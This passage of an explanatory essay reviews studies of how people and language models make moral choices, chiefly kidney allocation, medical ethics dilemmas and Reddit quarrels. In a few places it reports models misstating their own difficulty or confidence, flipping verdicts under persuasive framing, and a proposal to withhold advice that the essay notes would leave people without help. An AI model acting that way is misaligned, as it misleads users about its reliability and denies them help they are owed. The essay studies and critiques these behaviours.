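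People's reasons also matter for new cases. Some participants counted drinking or smoking against a patient because it might ruin the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for their own disease. Two such people could easily get the same threshold and the same weight from a survey. If the patient then stopped drinking for good, only the first person would have a reason to change their answer, and neither model would show this difference.

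Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute mattered. One had ruled out working hours, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their answers, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math" so that nobody had to feel guilty, while another was frightened by the idea of a system without empathy.

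A linear model may still be a fair approximation of what many of the people interviewed were trying to do. When the researchers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many said that adding up weighted attributes was closest to their own, though those asked about their weights could only rank them and not give precise figures.

The sample was only 20 American laypeople. The researchers didn't set out to recruit transplant doctors, who might reason differently. Even in a random sample, ten out of 20 would be consistent with anything from about 27% to 73% of the public. People who sign up for online interviews may also be unusually comfortable with technology, and the reasons they give aloud may not be the ones that led to their choices. But the study's main point doesn't depend on a precise percentage. If some people use thresholds, some add up points and some go by a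 single attribute, then fitting one kind of formula to everybody will misdescribe many of them.

### The same question on another day

Keswani and colleagues took their pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which US participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and attributes shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, the 52 people who answered enough questions gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy pairs, but 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

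Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over those answers. The number of attributes on which the patients differed didn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five. The best predictor was how close the two patients' scores were in the model fitted to each participant.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will waver over close calls, since giving A a 55% chance implies that the person will sometimes pick B. A tool hides that wavering when it rounds the 55% to "give the kidney to A". Answers to close calls are also the most useful for learning where a person draws the line, but the least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore warns that programs which pick their own next question need careful checks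 on how much a person's answers are likely to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different days, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the same-person models used only one session each, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, and less data means more error. The researchers also simulated people who always followed a fixed list of rules, and even their single-session models agreed only about 88% of the time. So more than half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person could come from fitting a model to 60 answers. The rest suggests that people change how they decide from day to day, but the samples were small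 and nobody had a stake in the outcome.

### Letting people toss a coin

Most such surveys use a forced choice, in which people must pick A or B. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, let 62 people choose to flip a coin instead and required another 60 to pick A or B. Both groups answered the same 15 kidney questions.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
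|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

People who could toss a coin did so in 30% of their answers. Many who chose the coin toss apparently leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it. If they had tossed the coin only when they were indifferent, splitting the coin votes evenly should reproduce the forced-choice result. An even split gives the more popular patient 77% of the vote, compared with 83% under forced choice. Discarding the coin votes gives 89%, which doesn't match the forced-choice result either.

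McElfresh and colleagues then tested five explanations on a larger group. People might toss a coin because the patients are nearly equal, for example, or because both have a strong claim, or because neither is better in every respect. Near-equality fitted best for 27% of the people who used the coin at least once, and two strong claims for 21%. A neural network fitted best for another 28%, but it doesn't explain why anyone was undecided. The standard formula with no special account of indecision fitted best for only 5%. The exact shares are uncertain because each model was fitted to just 20 answers per person, but people probably don't all mean the same thing by "undecided".

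Forcing people to choose can also distort what a model learns, in a way that is easy to miss. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most toss a coin if they are allowed to. A program trained only on the forced answers would give that one drink a lot of weight, and would then count it against every patient who drinks slightly more than another. Researchers have since given language models choices of this kind, for instance in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).

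### Can the model correct people's mistakes?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that moral considerations interact, that fault and dependents can't be measured in a common unit, and that people judge the same case differently on different days. Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote the three studies of stability, indecision and reasoning described above. Their defence is that a model needn't copy people's errors, because it could predict what people would say if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

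In this hybrid method, people supply the relevant categories and machine learning supplies their weights. Researchers first ask the public and medical staff which attributes should and shouldn't affect who gets a kidney. They edit the list, fill gaps from moral theory, and test the result on new participants. Then they pose conflicts between the attributes, with a coin toss as an option, and fit a model to each person's choices. The last step is to correct for ignorance, confusion, and bias. To measure ignorance, they would give people more information and see whether their answers change. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of attributes from three to nine. To reduce bias, they would withhold facts such as race and check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

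The correction for ignorance is well supported, since several of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of information. The correction for confusion looks weaker. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people wavered more when the call was close. The study can't show that closeness caused the wavering, but if it did, presenting fewer attributes wouldn't necessarily help, because the call could still be close, although nine attributes might well confuse people in a way that five didn't. In some close calls, even an informed, clear-headed person might answer at random.

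Bias is the hardest error to correct. Nearly everyone in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's early surveys agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth shouldn't matter, so a program can remove their influence without taking sides. But interviewees disagreed about criminal records. Some wanted to count serious violent crime, while others feared that this would carry existing social biases into medicine. Deciding whether the first group is biased means answering the moral question they disagree about, and no experiment can settle that. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they only want to help people apply their own standards. That limit is sensible, but it means the method corrects errors people already recognise and leaves deeper disagreements unresolved.

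Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the decision with the surgeon and use the program as a second opinion. If its answer differs from the surgeon's, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. This is a good use for such a model, because a tired surgeon might otherwise have no check at all. But if models of the same surgeon from different days disagreed on a fifth of all pairs, many of the program's objections would be noise. It would make more sense to train it on many sessions and have it flag a decision only when the gap between the scores is large.

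They also have a bigger plan, "artificial improved democracy", which would apply the method to law, business and personal life and could combine individual models into models of whole groups. The surgeon can look at the program's output and ask, "Is that really what I think?", but no one person can check a group model this way. They give one sentence to the fear that users will lose their own moral skills, calling such dangers "overblown" and outweighed by the benefits, and offer no evidence.

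### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

Delphi takes the crowd approach much further. Users type a description of an everyday act, and it returns a short judgement. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) first described the system, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

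Delphi is a language model that is not given a list of attributes but is trained on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On situations it had not seen, its output matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. That is impressive for such varied material, and it shows that a model can learn how context changes an ordinary judgement. However, for one accuracy measure the researchers combined acts that people call good with acts they leave to personal discretion, even though telling someone that an act is good is rather different advice from telling them it is up to them.

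Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of 8,094 statements that some group of people has a basic right, most often when the people were poor or homeless. It treated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many find it offensive. It also misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which hardly any human would get wrong. Such trade-offs are rare in its training data, as refusals of treatment were in METHAD's. A hybrid version adds rules such as "do not kill" and looks for the most consistent overall judgement. It did 3.7% better on provocative questions and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

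*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticized the first release within about a month. The fullest critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), argues that such models are "unsafe at any accuracy". It recalls a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Weighing the ox could check that guess, but no measurement can settle a moral question, and the average view may be a prejudice. Hostility to Roma people is a majority opinion in parts of Europe, and a model trained on opinions there could easily repeat it.

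Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting what people would say. Talat and colleagues reply that an output such as "it's wrong" works as a prescription whatever its makers intend. They are right about the output, but this part of the problem is easy to fix by rewording it. "Most of the US crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" is a description, and it would be more informative if it included how many disagreed.

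Their other objections are harder to answer. A line of text leaves out who is acting and most of what led up to the act. Societies also change their moral views through argument, as they did over slavery, and a model that combines past answers gives people nobody to argue with. The crowdworkers don't know how the model uses their judgements and can't defend or withdraw them. Jiang and colleagues themselves write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions.

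## Do language models show less doubt and disagreement than people?

A Delphi judgement doesn't show how many people would disagree with it. General-purpose language models such as GPT and Claude could do better, because they can answer in paragraphs and point out that a case is close. When testing whether they do, it helps to distinguish disagreement from doubt. People disagree when they give different answers, and a person is in doubt when they hesitate, change their answer or decline to choose. Researchers have sometimes measured disagreement and drawn conclusions about doubt, even though people can disagree while each of them is certain.

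### Fourteen choices about a kidney

The most detailed comparison is *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They asked nine language models, released between early 2024 and spring 2025, the questions that people had answered in earlier kidney studies.

The first test used 14 pairs of patients. Each patient was 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, had up to two drinks a day and had up to two dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one of these attributes. The other five involved a conflict, such as an 18-year-old with no dependents against a 32-year-old with two. Each model answered the whole series 60 times, in the same order as the human participants and with its earlier answers still in view.

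People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The models did so in between 0.2% (Llama 3.3) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs. Each model gave 840 answers, so Llama departed from its usual choice about twice and Claude about 52 times. These percentages only measure how much a model's answers vary, so a model can score near zero and still disagree with most people. For instance, when two patients differed only in how many dependents they had, most people preferred the one with more, while Claude usually preferred the one with fewer.

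An answer that a model gives consistently may also be unstable. In one pair, the only difference was that one person had one drink a day and the other had two. GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in all 60 runs at the standard temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the researchers repeated the question ten times at a lower temperature and ten times at a higher one, GPT-4o chose the heavier drinker every time. Randomness alone seems an unlikely explanation for the same reversal at both lower and higher temperatures, especially since several other models reversed on the same question. The way the question was presented may also have changed. Still, anyone who saw only the first 60 answers would have thought that GPT-4o had a settled preference.

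### When one attribute decides everything

For the second test, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patient profiles, which can be paired in 28 ways. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all 28 pairs. The researchers ran each model through the same pairs 30 times.

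People and models agreed on the top two profiles and the bottom two. They differed on the middle profiles, where the attributes conflict. People tended to put youth ahead of light drinking, and many of the models did the reverse.

The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. They would give the kidney to a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and has had skin cancer over a healthy 70-year-old who drinks once a month. People sometimes choose the older patient in such a case. Economists call DeepSeek's pattern a lexicographic ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In the weighted sums used to model kidney choices, this means giving age so much weight that nothing else can outweigh it. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave drinking the same priority.

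Averaging may partly explain the contrast with people. Suppose 60 out of 100 people always choose the younger patient and the other 40 always choose the lighter drinker. Each person follows a single attribute, but the group's 60–40 split looks like a balance of the two. Keswani and colleagues interviewed at least one person who fell back on a single attribute when the choice was hard. The 28 comparisons therefore can't show that a typical person weighs the attributes more subtly than DeepSeek does. They do show that people as a group don't apply one priority to every patient, whereas a hospital that relied on DeepSeek would.

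The researchers also used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study of stability. On the easy pairs, where over 90% of people typically agreed, the models chose the same patient as people did. On several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient that most people had not. The models gave more weight to expected years of life and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Models also often chose against patients with a record of serious crime, even when those patients had child dependents or drank less. A hospital trying out a model could easily miss these differences, because it would probably start with cases where the staff already know the answer.

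### Offering the models a coin

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 questions with the option to flip a coin, to test whether the models had seemed decisive only because they had to pick someone. The models hardly ever chose the coin flip, which people had used in 30% of their answers in the study by McElfresh and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did.

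The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or "I need more information". The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Models do sometimes hand a decision back to a person, however. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) let eight models either act on their own prediction or pass the case to a person. The four main tasks involved hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film ratings. Each model also saw how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. GPT-5 mini kept most decisions once the rule's accuracy passed about 53%. Llama 3.3, which almost never varied its kidney choices, was more cautious. The trend in its answers implies that it would pass more than half of its cases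 to a person even if the rule were always right.

These tasks weren't moral dilemmas, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that rarely choosing a coin toss is weak evidence that a model is generally unable to hold off on a decision. The model may have learned, as many doctors would agree, that it's responsible to ask a colleague but not to toss a coin over a patient's life.

### Training a model on human answers

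Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether further training would make models' choices more like people's. They took 40 kidney choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on each person's first 30, and tested them on the remaining ten. Qwen-3-14B, released by Alibaba in 2025, improved the most, predicting 58.0% of people's choices before training and 76.7% afterwards. That is a large gain from only 3,960 examples, but a simple decision tree trained on the same answers predicted 77.6%.

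When people could also toss a coin, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 45.2% to 65.8%. None of the four models tossed a coin before training, and they often did afterwards. But over 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they didn't toss a coin in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

Those two figures sound worse than they are. The models saw a description of the two patients and nothing about the person answering. Suppose that for every pair, 30% of people toss a coin and nothing shows which ones. If a model also tossed a coin 30% of the time, 70% of its tosses would be for people who had decided, and it would miss 70% of the people who tossed a coin. Some pairs surely divide people more than others, so a good model should beat those numbers. But it couldn't get close to zero errors without knowing something about the individual.

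The training clearly taught the models to decline more often, but it is harder to tell whether they learned which cases are close. A fairer test would compare how often people and models toss the coin for each type of pair.

### One model and many people

The comparison seems unfair because the 17.3% figure for human disagreement comes from many people, while each of the other figures comes from a single model. One surgeon who answered the same question 60 times would also mostly give the same answer, as people did in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, especially on easy pairs. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one attribute, so a single person might look about as consistent as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

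Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. They compare the whole set of a model's answers with the range of answers people give because many users would query the same system repeatedly. They also tested whether models could imitate a person after seeing a few of that person's choices. The models failed, so a hospital couldn't easily restore the range of answers by asking one model to play several people.

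The reply is convincing about disagreement. If 60 surgeons each follow their own judgement in close cases, a 55-year-old father may lose out at one hospital and get the kidney at another, but if they all follow a model that always prefers the younger patient, he will lose out at every hospital. The reply doesn't help with doubt, because the spread of people's answers doesn't show how sure each person was. The coin-toss experiment is better evidence about doubt, though models may simply be biased against coin tosses.

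### Difficult choices with predictable answers

A model can also express doubt in words. In *Crocodile Tears*, later published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) asked models how difficult they found a decision and compared their answers with their choices. The method, borrowed from psychology, relies on "sacred" values, such as human safety, that people are reluctant to trade for money or convenience.

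The method uses three types of choice. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In one example, the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer for its workers or to reduce its pollution, but not both.

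In April 2025, the researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.2 90B 15 times each. The models answered on a sliding scale and could stay at the midpoint.

| Type of choice | Difficulty for people | Models' average difficulty rating | Models chose option 1 | Midpoint | Models chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Lowest | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | Middle | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
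| Tragic | Highest | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

People find tragic choices harder than routine ones. The models rated the two about equally hard, except Claude, which rated the routine choices harder. In the routine choices, the models stayed at the midpoint about half the time. In the tragic ones, they chose the same option in 87% of trials, whereas people in earlier research split roughly evenly.

Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears because the models call a decision difficult and then almost always favour the same values. In the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, Hubbard warns that such a model may earn users' trust "under false pretenses". In the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, Kidd calls the ambivalence "purely superficial" and the tested models "now outdated".

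The accusation of insincerity goes too far, because a judge can find a case agonising and still reach the same verdict at a second hearing. The even split among people again comes from comparing many individuals, some of whom may have been quite sure. The experiment also used only two tragic dilemmas, and in both, option 1 dealt with a direct threat to human safety, which is a defensible reason to choose it.

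The order of the options may also have affected the answers. In routine choices, where nothing sacred was at stake, the models favoured option 1 by 26 to 3 when they didn't choose the midpoint. The paper doesn't report any trials with the options reversed, so a preference for whichever option comes first could explain part of the 87%.

When a colleague calls a decision very difficult, people reasonably infer that it could have gone the other way. Despite these objections, they shouldn't infer this when a model says it, because these models used the same words about decisions they made the same way nearly every time.

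### Should a model decline to recommend?

Hubbard and colleagues suggest that when a question involves real moral ambiguity, the model should alert the user to it and give no recommendation. They call this a simple fix and hope it would help people recognise situations that call for their own moral judgement.

The fix depends on the model recognising such situations, which the difficulty ratings in the same study suggest isn't simple. The models rated a choice between two jobs about as hard as one between workers' safety and pollution. A program that withheld advice whenever the rating was high would therefore also refuse to help someone choose between jobs. It would need a different test, such as whether each option sacrifices something people regard as sacred.

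Research on questions without moral content points to a similar difficulty. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B on questions that the available information couldn't settle. For example, someone's ranking of 21 paintings doesn't show whether they would rather own their favourite or the other 20. In such comparisons, all four models almost always preferred the set with the highest-ranked item, and they seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. DeepSeek followed the same dictionary-like rule with patients' ages.

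Adding "not enough information" as an answer option helped in some tasks. On one type of question, it made Gemini better at recognizing what it couldn't answer, but it also led Claude to choose that option when the stated preferences determined the answer. Instructing models to withhold advice could likewise leave people without help when a case has a clear answer.

A model that recognised tragic choices perfectly would still need to offer something in place of a recommendation. An ethics committee would learn nothing new from a bare disclaimer. Hubbard and colleagues also want models to set out the trade-offs and the weight they give to each value, which would be much more useful. For the woman with dementia and cancer, the model could withhold its verdict on chemotherapy and still explain that the answer depends on how she tolerates hospital visits and what she used to say about living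 longer.

### Sixty medical dilemmas

If one model gives nearly the same answer every time, a doctor might consult several. In October 2026, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues published *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit of how often five models agree. They wrote 60 medical dilemmas and put each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

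Taking each model's most frequent answer, any two models agreed 79% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models answered yes in about 36.5% of cases, so two answers picked at random would match with a probability of about 0.365² + 0.635² = 0.536. The observed agreement was 0.790, which gives κ = (0.790 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the models achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

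At least one model dissented in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. Llama 3 8B, the oldest of the five, was the only dissenter in 13 of these. A doctor who consulted only the other four would have received a unanimous answer in 45 of the 59 cases, or 76%.

Models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues examined the explanations in seven cases where every model answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. The sample is tiny, but a doctor who saw only five identical answers would not know that the models' reasons differed.

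The models also reported how confident they were that their answers were correct. The median ranged from 0.75 for Claude, which the instructions defined as "reasonably high", to 0.95 for Gemini, defined as "very high". These are high figures for dilemmas to which the researchers deliberately assigned no correct answers. The more confident models didn't give steadier answers either. Gemini changed its answer at least once in 10% of cases, while Claude never did. With only five models this could be a coincidence, but the results give doctors no reason to treat higher reported confidence as a sign of a more reliable adviser.

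In the audit, models had to answer yes or no, with no option such as "it depends". Claude refused to answer one case all three times, and the researchers recorded no answer for it. The median scenario was 18 words long. At that length, the cancer case might read: "An elderly woman with advanced dementia has cancer. Chemotherapy may extend her life but would cause serious suffering." This version leaves out the daughter, the old letter and the milder regimen. The researchers say that such short cases don't reproduce the complexity of a real ethics consultation, and their panel had no trained ethicist. High confidence in a yes or no may partly reflect how little the models were given to be unsure about.

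*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, an earlier study from the Mayo Clinic, shows why agreement among models can mislead. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B). The physicians agreed well with one another (κ = 0.77), and so did the models (κ = 0.73). But each model agreed much less with the physicians' majority (κ = 0 for Gemini, 0.14 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4o). Someone who consulted all three models would often have received the same answer from each, even though most of the physicians rejected it.

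Mugu and colleagues then revised their instructions and questions until the results stopped improving, which raised the kappas to between 0.73 and 0.82. They measured this on the same 44 cases they had used for the revisions, so the kappas might well be lower on new cases. Some revisions also hinted at the answer. In one case, a nine-year-old girl has broken her elbow at school and needs non-urgent surgery. Asked whether the surgeon can proceed, Gemini answered yes. Asked instead whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no because her parents hadn't agreed. The person who asked for the revision had presumably noticed that something was missing, but a user who hadn't thought of consent would have had no reason to rephrase the question.

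### Are newer models less certain?

| Study | Models | Years of release |
|---|---|---|
| Mugu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* (main tests) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | 2024–2025 |
| Hubbard and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.2 90B | 2024–2025 |
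| Mitsuyama and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 8B | 2024–2025 |

None of these models is from 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the kidney or trade-off experiments with newer ones. The best evidence of a trend comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), which tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, in November 2025. Each dilemma gave a good reason to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times and had to choose one of two actions.

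Nineteen of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek tended to follow it more consistently than older ones. Research from 2023 had found models much closer to an even split on such dilemmas. The newer models were more decisive, at least when they had only two options.

A newer model didn't clearly match people better than an older one. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas given to the models, and sorted the dilemmas by whether most people kept the rule, most broke it, or opinion was divided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell into the same category as people in half of the dilemmas, and the older GPT-4o mini in 65%.

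*ABHBench* (2026) compares moral choices with other kinds of choice. Every model tested was more stable on the moral choices, and most were also more certain. This may be surprising, given how much people disagree about moral dilemmas.

### Is human indecision worth copying?

All these comparisons treat human behaviour as the benchmark, which the philosopher Lazar rejects in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. Lazar argues that human limitations shouldn't set the limit for AI, and regards giving the same answer to the same question as a minimum requirement for moral competence. On this view, a model that always makes the same choice about who should receive a kidney has an advantage over a surgeon whose choice would change from one day to the next.

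Lazar is right that wavering has no value in itself. Two patients with identical claims shouldn't get different advice because the doctor asked on different days. People also have poor reasons for not choosing. In Penn State's announcement of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because "they don't want to accept agency". A model trained to toss coins as often as people do would copy that reluctance along with any insight into the case.

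A model can be consistent and still lack a coherent set of values. Lazar and colleagues tested for coherence by writing seven versions of an outcome, each better than the one before, and comparing all of them with the same alternative. A model with coherent preferences should choose the better versions more often. The best models scored only between 70% and 80%. Lazar also judges a response by whether it is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that dilemmas have one right answer. If several answers fall within that range, giving the same one every time doesn't make it better than the others.

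The reasons people are undecided matter more than how often they are undecided. Someone who declines to choose because a fact is missing has noticed something useful, and a model should ask for that fact. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims may toss a coin to give each the same chance. A model that always breaks such ties in favour of the younger patient gives the older one no chance wherever people use it. A tool should not imitate someone who simply doesn't want to be responsible.

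Disagreement among people is worth reporting even when no individual is in doubt, because a doctor should know that reasonable colleagues or relatives may object. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible recommendations, with calibrated figures for how often each occurs. For the woman with cancer, a tool could report that seven out of ten clinicians favoured comfort care in similar cases and that the other three gave more weight to her earlier wish to live as long as possible. Those numbers would have to come from real clinicians. Running a model 60 times is much cheaper, but in these experiments nearly all 60 runs would usually have given the same answer.

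## Do language models respond to the details that matter morally?

A model that gives the same answer 60 times in a row may still change it when somebody tells the story differently. Good advice should change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the way the case is told changes. The advice should probably change if staff find a letter in which the woman with dementia refused chemotherapy, but it shouldn't change if a nurse, rather than the daughter, types up the same facts.

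### The same quarrel in other words

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much models' moral verdicts depend on the way a story is told. They used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post three times. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or ask for more information. Another model then wrote 11 altered versions of each post, and the four models made 129,156 judgements of these versions.

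| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Add that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add that most people say the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint | Replace "I" with "the main person" | 24.3% |

Some of these flips are random, since a model can change its verdict on an unaltered post. When a model judged the same original post three times, at least one verdict differed 8.3% of the time on average, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of surface edits as noise.

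That comparison slightly favors the models, because three runs have more chances to produce a mismatch than a single new verdict does. If a model departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time, three runs will disagree about 14% of the time. So surface edits probably had some effect, most clearly on GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts. At least one edit was also not trivial, since it removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image.

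Models changed their verdicts between viewpoints far more often than noise could reasonably explain. Even GPT-4.1 changed 17.2% of its verdicts. But the viewpoint versions also used new instructions and answer labels. "Asshole" became "at fault", and a person can be at fault without being an asshole. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* had already found that subtle changes to labels can alter a model's apparent moral preferences. The 24.3% therefore probably overstates the effect of viewpoint alone. Some change may even be reasonable, since a careful reader might trust a neutral report more than an account by someone involved in the quarrel.

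The models' change of verdict on a post about tea is harder to defend. The narrator's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey and was upset when the narrator questioned her choice. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models now blamed the narrator. The defensive remark may reflect the narrator's attitude, but it doesn't change what happened.

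Verdicts that nobody or both sides were to blame changed most often, and verdicts that the other party was to blame changed least often. This is a problem for an adviser because people are more likely to want advice about a quarrel when it is unclear who is to blame.

### How the answer format changes the verdict

The designer of an advisory tool decides what the model must produce and in what order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four formats on a sample of 1,200 texts. The answers in this table are invented, but they follow the tendencies the researchers found.

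| Format | What the model receives | Possible answer about the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | The story, with instructions to choose a label and then explain it | "You are at fault. It was her decision." |
| Explanation first | The same, but the explanation comes before the label | "You meant well, and she was right to want a say. No one is at fault." |
| Separate instructions | The verdict-first instructions in a setup message, and only the story in the user's message | "You are at fault. You put pressure on her." |
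| Free text | The story alone | "It's hard to watch someone suffer. You could ask her what would help." |

The three formats with labels agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. Free text differed most. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of verdict-first answers but in 9.2% of free-text answers. About a fifth of the free-text answers neither blamed nor cleared anyone.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that verdicts matched across all three formats they compared with the verdict-first one in only 35.7% of cases. That figure appears to include free text. Across the three formats with labels, each model's verdicts matched in 59% to 68% of cases. A separate model assigned labels to the free-text answers. In a check of 59 answers, it agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with another 56%, while the raters agreed with each other 68% of the time. Some of the apparent changes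 in verdict are therefore labelling errors, although the model did much better at the simpler task of judging whether an answer blamed the narrator at all.

The sample also exaggerates the effect of format. It contains equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so in half of them nobody or everybody is to blame, and those verdicts change easily. In the full collection, most verdicts blamed the other party, and those are the most stable. The researchers conclude that format matters more than anything they changed in the stories, but they compared two different mixtures of cases.

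Even so, the differences are large enough to worry a designer. On 100 unaltered posts, moving the same instructions into a setup message flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Yet GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same question several times. A designer who compared the two models on that test would have picked GPT-4.1 as the steadier adviser, and could then have changed over a third of its verdicts by rearranging the prompt.

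A hospital may put a label at the top of the screen because busy staff read the top line, without realizing that this layout also affects whom the tool blames. Nobody using the tool can see when another layout would have given a different answer. The designer could run each case in several formats and mark the verdict as uncertain when the answers differ. Using a model that reasons at length before answering isn't a substitute for this check. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict across the three formats with labels in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it.

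### A refusal that no longer existed

A model can also ignore a change that should matter. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (npj Digital Medicine, July 2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and medical ethics cases. In one case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the text so that the parents had already consented. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the team work, reports that many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

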